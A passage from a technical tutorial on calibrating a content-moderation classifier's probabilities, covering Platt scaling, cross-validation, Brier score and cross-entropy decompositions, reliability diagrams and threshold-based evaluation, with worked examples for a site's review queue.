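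The fit is good enough for the site's review band. With thresholds of 0.04 and 0.90, the site accepts group A automatically and moderators read B and C. Using the observed shares would lead to the same decisions and the same total cost. Group A falls only narrowly below the lower threshold, since 0.036 is less than one standard error below 0.04.

The site can also invert the curve to convert its thresholds to the classifier's own scale. On that scale, the software should accept messages with a probability below 0.057 and remove those above 0.968.

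### Why the input should be a logit

Silva Filho and colleagues advise transforming probabilities, for example into logits, before applying Platt scaling, because the method is meant for scores without limits. For the site's three groups this would make no difference. The probabilities 0.05, 0.50 and 0.95 are evenly spaced, as are their logits, so a curve fitted to either gives the same three results. The two curves differ between and beyond those points. With raw probabilities as input, f can't exceed 1, where the fitted curve reaches only 0.890, so no message could pass the site's removal threshold of 0.90. With logits, a classifier probability of 0.99 becomes 0.962, and the software removes the message.

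*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) reports the same problem in simulations of rare events. In one simulation, about 0.2% of cases were positive. Even with a million cases for calibration, Platt scaling without the logit severely underestimated the probabilities of the cases most likely to be positive. Using the logit largely solved the problem.

The formula in scikit-learn uses whatever the classifier outputs as f, so an operator whose classifier outputs only probabilities should convert them to logits first. A probability of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, so the operator has to replace it with a value slightly above 0 or below 1.

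### Smoothed targets

The fit above used targets of 1 and 0. Platt recommends targets slightly inside that range. With N+ positives and N− negatives in the calibration data, they are

t = (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2) for positives and t = 1/(N− + 2) for negatives.

The site has 136 violations and 864 harmless messages, so the targets are 137/138 = 0.993 and 1/866 = 0.001. Using them changes the three fitted probabilities only slightly, to 0.037, 0.320 and 0.853.

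In a small sample the change is much larger. Suppose the site calibrates a separate score for threats and has 3 threats among 50 labelled messages. The targets are then 4/5 = 0.80 and 1/49 = 0.02. If the three threats also happen to have the three highest scores, a steeper curve always fits targets of 1 and 0 better, so A grows without limit and the probabilities go to 0 and 1. The smoothed targets prevent this, because a curve that is too steep overshoots them. The smoothed targets come from Bayes' rule. Someone who starts with no idea how common positives are and then sees N+ positives in a row should give the next case a probability of (N+ + 1)/(N+ + 2) of being positive. Smoothing also adds a small bias. In this example the fitted probabilities average 6.7%, although 6% of the messages are threats.

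Even with smoothing, predicted probabilities can fall outside the two targets at extreme scores, because the targets replace the labels in the data but don't limit the fitted curve. On the site's smoothed curve, a message with a stated probability of 0.0001 gets 0.0002, well below the lower target of 0.001. An operator who wants a firm limit on how certain the software can be therefore has to impose it separately. *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) incorrectly states that smoothing keeps every predicted probability between the targets.

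### Finding A and B reliably

Whichever targets the operator uses, F is convex (bowl-shaped) in A and B, so any minimum the search finds is the lowest point. With z = Af + B, each message adds tz + ln(1 + exp(−z)) to F. The first term is a straight line in z and the second curves upwards everywhere. Since z is linear in A and B, their sum is convex in A and B too. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007) prove that F is convex from its second derivatives in *A note on Platt's probabilistic outputs for support vector machines*. They also show that F is strictly convex unless all the scores are equal, in which case many pairs of A and B give the same probability.

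Platt published pseudocode for the search, and Lin and colleagues found a bug in it. The loop that adds up F should compare each case with its own target, but it compares every case with the variable t, which still holds the last case's target from an earlier loop.

Lin and colleagues also found that the arithmetic can fail. If Af + B is large, exp(Af + B) can exceed the largest number the computer can store. If p is very close to 1, the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so 1 − p becomes zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. With f = 1, A = −64 and B = 0, the true value of 1 − p is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, but double-precision arithmetic returns zero. Platt's code handled this by making log(0) return −200. Lin and colleagues avoid the subtraction. With z = Af + B, they compute each case's contribution to the loss as tz + ln(1 + exp(−z)) when z is zero or more, and as the equivalent (t − 1)z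 + ln(1 + exp(z)) when z is negative, so the exponential never exceeds 1.

Lin and colleagues' last change was to replace Platt's search method. Platt used a version of the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which takes larger steps after each success and smaller ones after each failure. Lin and colleagues knew of no proof that this version always reaches the minimum. They used Newton's method instead, which estimates the location of the minimum from the slope and curvature of F and moves there. If the move doesn't lower F by enough, the algorithm halves it until it does, which is called backtracking. They proved that this method converges to the minimum.

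After fixing the bug in Platt's algorithm, they compared the two algorithms on 110 settings of a support vector machine for each of two datasets. On sonar, both reached an average F of 107.78 in just under six steps. On shuttle, Platt's algorithm produced an average of 589 overflow errors and stopped at an average F of 158.62 after eight steps, while the new one had no overflow errors and reached 157.83 in 6.7 steps. The average difference in F is small, but Platt's algorithm failed to find a decent solution in some settings.

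LIBSVM, a widely used package for support vector machines, has included the corrected algorithm since version 2.6. An operator can also use an ordinary logistic regression routine, as long as it accepts fractional targets and does not penalize large coefficients. Such a penalty would flatten the curve.

### Why scores on training cases mislead

The curve should be fitted to scores that resemble those the classifier will give to new messages, so its scores on its own training cases are unsuitable. Training a support vector machine puts many of the training cases exactly on the edge of the margin, at +1 or −1, but doesn't constrain new cases this way. Other classifiers learn accidental details of their training texts and so separate the training cases better than new ones. A curve fitted to those scores is too steep and, according to the scikit-learn documentation, gives probabilities too close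 to 0 and 1.

In a review queue, this error means that moderators never see some of the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier has partly memorised its training messages, and 79 of the 80 that score 0.95 are violations. The curve will map that score to about 0.99, which is above the removal threshold. If only 64 of the next 80 messages with that score are violations, the software will remove 16 harmless messages that a moderator should have seen.

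The harm from calibrating a classifier on its own training data depends on how closely it can fit that data. When Vovk and colleagues used the full training set for both training and calibration, they often got good results on larger datasets, but very poor ones with bagged decision trees, which average many trees and were otherwise their best classifier. The harm was much smaller in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026), which predicts the winners of video game matches. Fitting the curve to matches held back from training, instead of to the training matches, lowered the error only from 0.2257 to 0.2248.

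The simplest remedy is to split the labelled data, train the classifier on one part and fit the curve to the other. Platt suggests holding back 30%. The manual for Gist, another support vector machine package, gives 10% as an example and warns that the training data, the calibration data and the new cases must not overlap. However, the classifier can't train on the held-back cases, and the curve can be fitted only to them. Cross-validation allows every case to be used for both training the classifier and fitting the curve.

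A site that uses someone else's finished classifier usually doesn't need cross-validation. If the developer didn't train the classifier on the site's messages, none of the messages that the moderators label were in its training data. This is true of the site in the example, so it could fit its curve directly to all 1,000 labeled messages.

### The procedure step by step

An operator who trains the classifier can proceed as follows, with k usually five or ten:

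1. Set aside a test set and don't look at it until the end.
2. Divide the remaining labelled messages into k parts of about equal size, called folds. Keep related messages together, and give each fold about the same share of violations.
3. Train a classifier on all the folds except the first, then use it to score the messages in the first fold.
4. Do the same for each of the other folds, starting from an untrained classifier each time. Any step that learns from the labels, such as choosing which words to use as features, has to be repeated too.
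5. Every message now has one out-of-fold score, from a classifier that never saw it in training. Use these scores to fit either one curve per fold or a single curve for all of them.
6. Apply the finished system to the test set and compare its probabilities with the labels.

With 1,000 messages and five folds, each classifier trains on 800 and scores 200. About 27 of those 200 are violations.

### One curve or several

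By default, scikit-learn fits a separate curve to each fold and keeps all k classifiers. It runs each new message through every classifier and its matching curve, then averages the k probabilities. The main theoretical advantage is that each curve is applied only to scores from the classifier it was fitted to. Averaging several classifiers also tends to make the result slightly more accurate.

The site then has to store k classifiers and run each of them on every message, which is hardly practical if the classifier is a large language model. Each curve is also fitted to only 1/k of the labels. With five folds, the standard error for group A would be about 1.4 percentage points on each curve, up from 0.6. Averaging removes most of that noise but can't correct a fold whose curve has failed. It can also leave the probabilities a little too close to 0.5, because when the classifiers disagree,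 their average is less extreme than the most confident answer.

The alternative is to pool the out-of-fold scores, fit one curve to all of them and retrain a single classifier on all the data. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) does this on a hiring platform, where a random forest predicts whether the people a firm hires will stay. The paper fits one curve per firm to out-of-fold predictions and applies it to a forest trained on all of that firm's cases, so each new applicant needs only one prediction.

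This version assumes that the retrained classifier's scores mean the same as those of the k classifiers it replaces, which the operator can't check directly. The retrained classifier has seen more data than they did, 25% more with five folds and 11% more with ten, so it will probably separate new cases slightly better, and the curve will be a little too cautious. That is the safer error for a review queue, because it sends extra messages to moderators. The gap shrinks as k rises, but each extra fold requires another round of training. Pooling also assumes that the k classifiers use the same scale. If one generally gives higher scores than the others, no single curve will suit them all.

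The scikit-learn documentation lists shorter fitting time as an advantage of the single curve. That seems doubtful when training the classifier is the slow part, because the out-of-fold scores already take k rounds of training and the final classifier takes one more. The single curve clearly saves storage and reduces the time needed to score each message.

For most moderation queues, the single curve is the better choice. Violations are scarce, so it helps to use all of them to fit one curve. The classifier will also score far more messages than the operator ever labels, so the compute per message matters. Averaging makes sense when the classifier is small and takes little compute, and every fold has plenty of violations.

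### Mistakes in dividing the data

Spam and abuse often arrive in near-identical copies. If one copy is in the training folds and another is in the fold being scored, the model in effect scores a message it was trained on, and the fitted Platt curve is too steep. Alves and Vermeersch merged 195 repeated entries in their main dataset before training and kept questions about the same article together in either the training set or the validation set.

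*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calibrates each forecast with a curve fitted to all the other forecasts, including those made for the same question on other dates. The fitting data is therefore still linked to the forecast being calibrated, and the paper warns that its calibration results may be optimistic for that reason.

Messages by one author have a similar effect, because a classifier can learn to recognise the author instead of the violation. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) combines five-fold Platt scaling with a classifier of social media posts, and evaluates it on authors who don't appear in the training data. A moderation site should usually keep each author's messages in one fold as well. That may be too pessimistic if most of the site's traffic comes from regular users whose earlier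 messages will be in the training data. Training on older messages and calibrating on newer ones then imitates real use better.

**Folds without violations.** If a rare category has only five positives and the operator assigns messages to five folds at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one fold gets none. With ten positives, the chance is still 48%. When the system averages several curves, the curve fitted on the fold without positives gives every message a probability near zero, so a message that the other four curves put at 0.50 ends up at 0.40. If a class is missing from the training part instead, scikit-learn sets its probability to 0 for that fold, with much the same effect on the average. Spreading the positives evenly over the folds solves the problem as long as there are at least as many positives as folds. The single pooled curve is less vulnerable because it needs positives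 only in the data as a whole.

There can be too few positives to fit Platt scaling well, even when they are spread evenly. *Machine Learning Classification of Cryopathy Syndromes* (2026) applied Platt scaling separately to 14 medical categories. In the largest, with 144 cases, the average gap between stated and observed frequency fell from 14 percentage points to 0.4. But calibration got worse in ten of the 11 categories with fewer than 40 cases. Most of those ten started with gaps of under four points, so there was little to correct, and the noise in the fitted curve outweighed the benefit.

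An operator with several small categories can fit them together so that each benefits from the others' data. The forecasting paper does this for questions from nine sources, using one slope for all of them and a separate adjustment to B for each. A penalty keeps the adjustments small unless the data clearly support larger ones. A site could do the same for languages or types of violation, provided that about the same slope fits each.

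**Tuning on the calibration data.** Operators often try several settings of a classifier and keep the one that does best. If they compare settings on the same cases they later use to fit the curve, the chosen setting probably suits those cases unusually well, so they no longer count as new. Alves and Vermeersch reserved 15% of their training data for choosing settings. In cross-validation, operators can instead choose the settings within each set of training folds, without using the fold to be scored. This multiplies the training time, so an operator short of computing power may prefer to fix the settings in advance on a separate sample.

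Without an untouched test set, the operator has to check the Platt curve on the data it was fitted to. This makes the curve look only slightly better than it is, because a curve with two parameters can't adapt much to a thousand cases. The larger risk comes from the operator's other choices based on those data, especially the thresholds. Alves and Vermeersch tested this by choosing a threshold on nine tenths of their validation answers and applying it to the remaining tenth. The results hardly changed for their best classifier. For a weaker one that read only the text, they chose a threshold to make 97% of the automatic answers correct, but only 94.2% were, so nearly twice as many were wrong as planned.

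If labels are too scarce for a separate test set, a second round of cross-validation can replace it. The hiring paper divides its out-of-fold predictions into five parts, fits the curve to four and checks it on the fifth, then refits it to all five. The remaining gaps between predicted and observed retention, from 3.8 to 5.9 percentage points at the three firms, are therefore fairer estimates than a check on the fitting data would give. However, they come from curves fitted to four fifths of the data and applied to the out-of-fold forests' predictions. Testing the retrained forest that scores real applicants requires new labelled cases.

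## Measuring the result with the Brier score and cross-entropy

Platt scaling moved the site's three probabilities closer to the observed shares, which is easy to see in a table with three rows. A classifier with thousands of different scores needs a summary in one number. The two usual ones compare each message's probability p with its label y, which is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless message, and average the result over all messages:

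- Brier score: the mean of (p − y)²
- cross-entropy, or log loss: the mean of −ln p for violations and −ln(1 − p) for harmless messages

Lower is better for both the Brier score and cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the quantity F that Platt scaling minimises, divided by the number of messages. Published Brier scores come on two scales, because some count the squared error for one class and others add up the squared errors for both, which doubles the score. Brier's original definition adds up both, as does *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025).

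### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose that messages of some kind are violations with probability q, and the classifier gives them p. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

If the true probability is q and the classifier states p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the minimum is at p = q. The expected cross-entropy is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so its minimum is also at p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if stating the true probability is the only way to get the best expected result.

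Some scores, such as the mean absolute error |p − y|, fail this test. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which is linear in p, so the best prediction is always 0 or 1. In group B, where 40% of messages are violations, a classifier that outputs 0.40 has an expected error of 0.48, while one that outputs 0 has an expected error of 0.40. An operator who chose between calibration methods by absolute error would end up with a classifier that is never uncertain and puts no messages in the review band.

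### What a confident mistake costs

If the classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.01, the Brier score for that message is 0.98 and the cross-entropy is 4.6. At 0.0001, they are 0.9998 and 9.2. The Brier score for a message never exceeds 1, while cross-entropy rises by 2.3 each time the probability falls by a factor of ten and has no upper limit. A single violation with a probability of exactly 0 makes the cross-entropy of the whole test set infinite.

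Software usually avoids this by clipping, which raises any probability below a tiny value to that value and likewise caps probabilities near 1. The cross-entropy then depends on the clipping value. If one of the site's 1,000 messages were a violation that the classifier had given a probability of 0, clipping at 10⁻¹⁵ would make its loss 34.5 and raise the average by 0.035. Clipping at 10⁻⁶ would raise the average by 0.014. Both increases are comparable to the whole effect of miscalibration on the site's cross-entropy, so an operator should report the clipping value with the score. Clipping the probabilities that the queue uses is better still, because the score then describes the system as it runs.

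*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as the main measure in its benchmark of calibration methods because cross-entropy can be infinite. In a review queue, the site accepts a violation unread whether its predicted probability is 0.01 or 0.0001, yet cross-entropy is 4.6 higher at 0.0001 even though the outcome is the same. But a queue's hidden mistakes are among the removals and acceptances that nobody reads, and cross-entropy increases more for those mistakes than the Brier score does.

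### Splitting a score into its parts

The site's Brier score is 0.0682. To find out how much of that comes from wrong probabilities, take the messages with one stated probability P, of which a share o are violations. The algebra of the propriety proof applies with o in place of q, so their mean squared error is (P − o)² + o(1 − o). Now average over the groups, where group k holds a share w of all messages:

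Brier score = Σ w(P − o)² + Σ w·o(1 − o).

The second sum is the variance of the labels within the groups. The total variance, ō(1 − ō), where ō is the base rate, equals the variance within groups plus the variance between them. Substituting gives the decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = Σ w(P − o)² − Σ w(o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three terms are calibration error, resolution and uncertainty. For the site they are

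0.0033 − 0.0526 + 0.1175 = 0.0682.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share. Many papers call it reliability, which is confusing because lower values are better. Resolution measures how far the groups' violation rates differ from the base rate. It is subtracted because a classifier that separates messages well should get a lower score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no classifier can change it. Uncertainty minus resolution, 0.0649 here, is the refinement error, which is the score that would remain if calibration error were zero.

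Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, found a shorter route that needs only three scores. One is for the stated probabilities, one for the recalibrated probabilities, and one for the base rate given to every message. Calibration error is the first score minus the second (0.0682 − 0.0649). Resolution is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated one (0.1175 − 0.0649). This also works for cross-entropy, where the site gets

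0.0175 − 0.1690 + 0.3976 = 0.2461.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every proper score splits this way. For cross-entropy, the squared gap becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, o ln(o/P) + (1 − o) ln((1 − o)/(1 − P)), and the uncertainty term is the entropy of the labels.

The two scores give different rankings of the site's errors. Group B's probability is ten points too high and group A's is two points too high, but A has far more messages. On the Brier score, B accounts for 36% of the calibration error and A for 10%. On cross-entropy, B accounts for 14% and A for 22%, because near zero the divergence depends on the ratio between the probabilities, and 0.05 is two-thirds higher than 0.03. Cross-entropy better reflects what matters for this queue, because only the error in A crosses a threshold.

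Correcting the probabilities cannot reduce the refinement error. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits this error further, into noise that nobody could predict from the text and information that the classifier lost when it reduced the text to a score. If group B were a mixture of 60 messages that each had a 70% chance of being violations and 60 that each had a 10% chance, a classifier that could tell them apart would lower the Brier score by 0.0108, more than three times what perfect recalibration could achieve. Nobody can tell from the site's table whether such a mixture exists, because the probability of 0.40 is correct for the group as a whole.

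### A small change in score, a large change in reviews

| Probabilities | Brier score | Cross-entropy | Calibration error (Brier) | Messages in the review band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.0682 | 0.246 | 0.0033 | 920 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.0659 | 0.232 | 0.0010 | 200 |
| Observed shares | 0.0649 | 0.229 | 0 | 200 |
| Base rate for every message | 0.1175 | 0.398 | 0 | 1,000 |

Platt scaling lowers the Brier score by 3% and cross-entropy by 6%. It also removes 720 messages from the moderators' workload, a benefit an operator could miss by looking only at those two figures. Calibration error made up only 5% of the Brier score before scaling, and group A, which causes the extra reviews, contributed only a tenth of that error.

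Neither score depends on the site's thresholds, so a better score doesn't always lead to better decisions. Replacing the Platt-scaled probabilities with the observed shares improves both scores again but changes no decisions. The constant forecast scores far worse than the stated probabilities, but it implies reviewing everything, which cost less than acting on the stated probabilities.

### Judging calibration by itself

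According to scikit-learn's manual, a classifier can have a lower Brier score than another despite being less well calibrated, if it separates the classes much better. In the table, for example, the site's classifier has a much lower Brier score than the constant forecast but is less well calibrated.

The score does isolate calibration in one comparison, between the same classifier before and after a correction. Any real improvement must then come from calibration, because a correction that uses only the classifier's output can't add information about the text. It can lose information, for instance by giving the same probability to messages that previously had different ones, and the score then rises. The CalArena benchmark ranks methods by this before-and-after difference for that reason. For Platt scaling on the site's messages, the difference in Brier score is 0.0023.

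*Rethinking Early Stopping*, by Berta and colleagues, uses the same idea to define calibration error as the loss that the best possible correction would remove, and refinement error as the loss that would remain. An operator can therefore estimate both by fitting a correction and scoring the results, without sorting messages into groups. Platt scaling lowers the site's cross-entropy by 0.0145, which is 83% of the calibration error of 0.0175. The estimate is too low because the logistic curve doesn't fit the three groups exactly.

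The split also affects the choice of classifier. Neural networks learn in repeated passes over the training data, and developers usually keep the version with the lowest cross-entropy on held-back cases. Berta and colleagues found that an image classifier's two errors reached their lowest points at different times during training. The network was still getting better at separating the classes after its growing overconfidence had begun to raise the total cross-entropy. Keeping the version with the lowest cross-entropy *after* temperature scaling gave better final results on their image datasets and on most of 65 larger tabular datasets, though the results on small datasets were noisy. A site choosing between two classifiers can likewise fit a Platt curve to each before comparing their scores. Otherwise it may reject the better classifier because of miscalibration that the curve would have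 corrected.

All these estimates depend on the number of labels. The table's row for observed shares uses the same 1,000 labels to set the probabilities and to score them, and *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this overstates how much recalibration can improve the score. With three groups, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still show a calibration error of about 0.0004 by chance, so most of the site's 0.0033 is real. With 100 groups of ten messages, chance would contribute about 0.0065. With one message per group, every observed share is 0 or 1, and the entire Brier score counts as calibration error.

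#### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed share of positives against the stated probability, which shows where a classifier is miscalibrated. A calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal. The site's points are (0.05, 0.03), (0.50, 0.40) and (0.95, 0.80), all below the diagonal because the stated probabilities are too high. In the same diagram, Murphy's calibration error is the average squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and his resolution is the average squared vertical distance from the points to a horizontal line at the base rate. Both averages weight each point by its number of messages.

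For a classifier with many scores, the operator has to divide the range into bins and plot each bin's average probability against its share of positives. A histogram underneath should show how many messages each bin holds, because a point far off the diagonal may represent only six messages. For a queue, the bins should be narrow around the thresholds. Ten equal bins would combine all messages from 0 to 0.10 into one point, and the site's lower threshold is in the middle of that range.

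#### Slope and intercept

Two numbers can summarise the diagram's shape. Fit the logistic regression

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b·ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one. A calibrated classifier has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are not extreme enough, as Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, explain. This is the same regression as Platt scaling on logits, so the site already has the answer: a slope of 0.865 and an intercept of −0.745, with standard errors of about 0.06 and 0.13. The stated probabilities are therefore somewhat too extreme as well as too high.

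After Platt scaling, the calibration slope and intercept on the fitting data are always exactly 1 and 0, so only new messages can test the correction. Even on new messages, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 don't rule out errors. For example, the site's Platt curve gives group B a probability of 0.32 when the observed share is 0.40. The slope and intercept can still be 1 and 0 in that case, but the reliability diagram would show the error.

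#### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed share, weighted by the number of messages in each bin. The site's ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.040, and Platt scaling lowers it to 0.019. ECE is popular because people can understand it without a formula. Before scaling, for example, the site's probabilities are wrong by four percentage points on average.

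The ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. Flach gives an example with eight rain forecasts of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, where it rained after the fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth. The ECE is 0.10 with bins of two, two, three and one forecasts. It is zero with two bins of four, because it rained after one of the first four, whose average forecast is 0.25, and after three of the last four, whose average is 0.75. Wide bins can hide errors because overstatements and understatements within a bin cancel out. Noise in narrow bins raises the ECE if the classifier is close to calibrated, because the ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap.

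Rafe and Das tested Jev, a model that answers fixed questions about a text with probabilities, on police reports of road crashes. Jev returned only multiples of 0.01, so they could compare each value with its own observed share instead of grouping values into bins. But Jev never returned 0, so its average probability for a rare event couldn't fall below 1%. For an event that official records show in 0.43% of crashes, the ECE against those records must be at least 0.57 percentage points, however well the model ranks the reports. A site looking for violations rarer than one in a hundred should check how many decimals its classifier returns.

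ECE is also limited to measuring calibration, so the constant forecast of 0.136 has an ECE of zero, better than Platt scaling's. For this reason, and because binned estimates of ECE favour corrections that work by binning, Berta and colleagues report it in *CalArena* only as a diagnostic. An operator who has to pick one correction should use a proper score to choose it, and use ECE and the diagram to understand what is still wrong.

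### Scoring the thresholds in use

The site acts on its probabilities at 0.04 and 0.90, and has little interest in how good they are near 0.60. Recent work shows how much each score cares about each threshold, and how to change that. Take a single threshold t. Charge t for a harmless message with a probability at or above it, 1 − t for a violation below it, and nothing otherwise. If L(t) is the charge for one message, then its Brier score is

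∫ 2L(t) dt

and its cross-entropy is

∫ L(t) / (t(1 − t)) dt,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) uses the general result that every strictly proper score for two classes is a weighted sum of these charges. Each charge requires knowing only which side of t the probability was on, so an auditor can estimate a score even if a vendor refuses to reveal the probabilities themselves.

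The Brier score gives all thresholds the same weight. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, observes that a threshold of 0.90 therefore counts as much as one of 0.05, even for someone who uses only one of them. Cross-entropy gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, as *Every pooling rule has its world* also notes. It gives a threshold of 0.04 about 6.5 times as much weight as one of 0.50, which suits the site better, but it also heavily weights thresholds the site would never use, such as 0.0001.

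Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, average only over a range of thresholds from a to b that the operator considers plausible. The calculation is simple. Move every probability below a up to a and every probability above b down to b, and compute the Brier score. Then do the same with the labels in place of the probabilities, subtract the second result from the first, and divide by b − a. (They describe the result as the average charge over the range, but it is twice that, which doesn't affect comparisons.)

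One test compared four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, and one of the models, built from decision trees, had been adjusted during training to focus on the 2% threshold. Its ordinary Brier score was much worse than that of the three other models, 0.0415 against 0.0263. When the score covered only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it was the best of the four, with 0.00055 against 0.00066. An operator who chose by the ordinary score would have rejected the model that performed best in the range relevant to the doctors' decision.

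Suppose the site's managers are sure only that the lower threshold should be between 0.03 and 0.05. Over that range, Platt scaling improves the score by 21%, compared with 3% on the ordinary Brier score. The classifier's uncorrected probabilities score exactly the same as the constant base rate because both put every message at 0.05 or above, so they don't help the site decide whether to accept a message or review it.

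If the prices are known, no averaging is necessary. With the site's prices, the cost of handling a message is exactly

50 × L(0.04) + 20 × L(0.90).

A harmless message at 0.95, for example, is above both thresholds and costs 50 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.90 = 20, which is the cost of a wrong removal. The total cost of the queue, which the thresholds were chosen to minimise, is therefore a proper score. It is not strictly proper, because all probabilities between the thresholds, such as 0.05 and 0.85, get the same score. This makes it weaker as a general measure, and it also has to be recalculated whenever a cost changes. It makes sense to fit the curve with cross-entropy, which uses all the labels, and to decide whether to deploy it by the cost at the site's own thresholds.

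*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) uses a smooth set of weights instead of a range with hard edges. It applies them to medical risk models and shows that the weighted score still splits into calibration and discrimination. Flores and colleagues object that few practitioners could justify the extra parameters such weights need, which seems right for a moderation team that is still arguing about how serious a missed violation is. Baranovski leaves out the severity of errors and measures the share of violations that a fixed policy acts on, minus the share of harmless messages. If the policy is to review or remove everything at 0.04 or above, the site's stated probabilities get 0 and the Platt-scaled ones get 0.72 (82% of violations minus 10% of harmless messages). The index shows the problem in group A very clearly, but it doesn't depend on the base rate, so it doesn't measure how many messages the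 moderators would have to read.

### Reporting the result

A Brier score is hard to interpret without its base rate. If 1% of messages are violations, a classifier that says 0.01 every time gets a Brier score of 0.0099 and a cross-entropy of 0.056. Both look far better than the site's figures, although the classifier has learned nothing. The usual remedy is a skill score,

1 − (score of the classifier) / (score of the base rate),

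which is 0 for the constant forecast and 1 for a perfect one. The site's Brier skill is 42% with the stated probabilities and 44% after Platt scaling. Baranovski's paper contains a helpful way to read the figure. For a calibrated classifier, Brier skill equals the average probability it gives to violations minus the average it gives to harmless messages. At the observed shares, those averages are 0.52 and 0.08, and the skill is 45%.

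Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when they are based on a proper score, though for the Brier score the problem becomes negligible with many cases. They also warn that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of cases, since one set may be harder to predict than another. Siegert adds that the overall base rate is often too easy a reference to beat. If violations are three times as common in one language as in another, a fair reference uses each language's own base rate. A classifier that has learned only to recognise the language will show no skill against that reference.

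Every observed share needs a confidence interval. In group A, 24 of 800 messages are violations, or 3%, and the exact 95% interval runs from about 2% to 4.4%. The interval contains the lower threshold of 0.04, so we can't tell from these labels whether moderators should read those 800 messages. At the same observed rate, the site would have to label about 1,500 messages from the group to bring the upper limit below 4%. That may be worth doing because many reviews depend on the answer.

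If one author wrote several of the messages, or many are near-copies, the labels carry less information than the same number of labels on unrelated messages. Rafe and Das had up to 16 judgments about each crash report, so they used a cluster bootstrap, which draws whole reports at random with replacement, recalculates the measure each time, and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. Because random variation inflates calibration error, they also shifted the resulting intervals to remove the average inflation. A site can resample authors in the same way.

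**Paired comparisons.** Platt scaling improves the site's Brier score by 0.0023, less than half the score's standard error of 0.006. Both scores, before and after scaling, are for the same messages, and most of the variation comes from messages that are hard either way. Subtracting message by message and averaging the differences therefore gives a standard error of 0.002, compared with about 0.008 if the two scores were treated as independent. Even so, the improvement in the Brier score could easily be chance. Cross-entropy improves by 0.0145 with a standard error of 0.006, which is fairly convincing, even after allowing for the 0.002 or so that a curve with two fitted numbers can be expected to lose on new messages. Rafe and Das compared yes-or-no decisions with McNemar's test, which counts only the cases where one method was right and the other wrong.

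Operators often label a larger share of uncertain messages than of easy ones, because random sampling would produce few labels in the middle of the range. Every measure then needs weights. Suppose the site takes a larger batch of messages with the same mix and labels 100 at each of the three scores. Without weights, the Brier score is 0.154 instead of the correct 0.068, and the apparent base rate is 41% instead of 13.6%. Weighting each label by its group's share of traffic divided by its share of the labels (2.4 for group A, 0.36 for B and 0.24 for C) corrects both figures.

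Weighting makes the estimate less precise, as if it came from a smaller number of equally weighted labels. A common formula for that number is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives about 150 for the 300 labels here. For Rafe and Das, whose largest weight was 189 times the smallest, 2,416 judgments were as informative as about 1,265 equally weighted ones. Weights also can't correct for messages that had no chance of being labelled. If the site keeps labels only from its review queue, it has none for the messages that the software accepted or removed, and it can't calculate a Brier score for the classifier as a whole. Reviewers can provide the missing labels by checking a small random sample of the automatic decisions.

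## Matching the correction to the classifier

Platt scaling gives the site's group B a probability of 0.32, although 40% of its messages are violations, because the logistic curve doesn't quite fit this classifier. The curve fits some classifiers much worse, and others need no correction. An operator can often guess the shape of the error from how the classifier produces its scores, but only labelled messages can confirm the guess.

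### How older classifiers distort their scores

The usual advice about corrections comes from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning* (2005). They trained ten kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from each of eight datasets, calibrated them on 1,000 more, and drew reliability diagrams for large test sets.

Support vector machines and boosted trees gave few scores near 0 or 1. Their scores were too close to the middle of the range, which makes the reliability diagram S-shaped. Boosting trains a series of decision trees, each concentrating on the cases that earlier trees got wrong, and then takes a weighted vote. This focus on hard cases makes the votes on easy cases less lopsided. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, show that the scores move further from 0 and 1 as trees are added. Platt scaling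 lowered the average cross-entropy of their boosted trees from 0.484 to 0.380.

Random forests, which average many trees, had a milder form of the same distortion on some datasets. A forest can output 0 only if every tree does, so an error by a single tree raises the average above 0.

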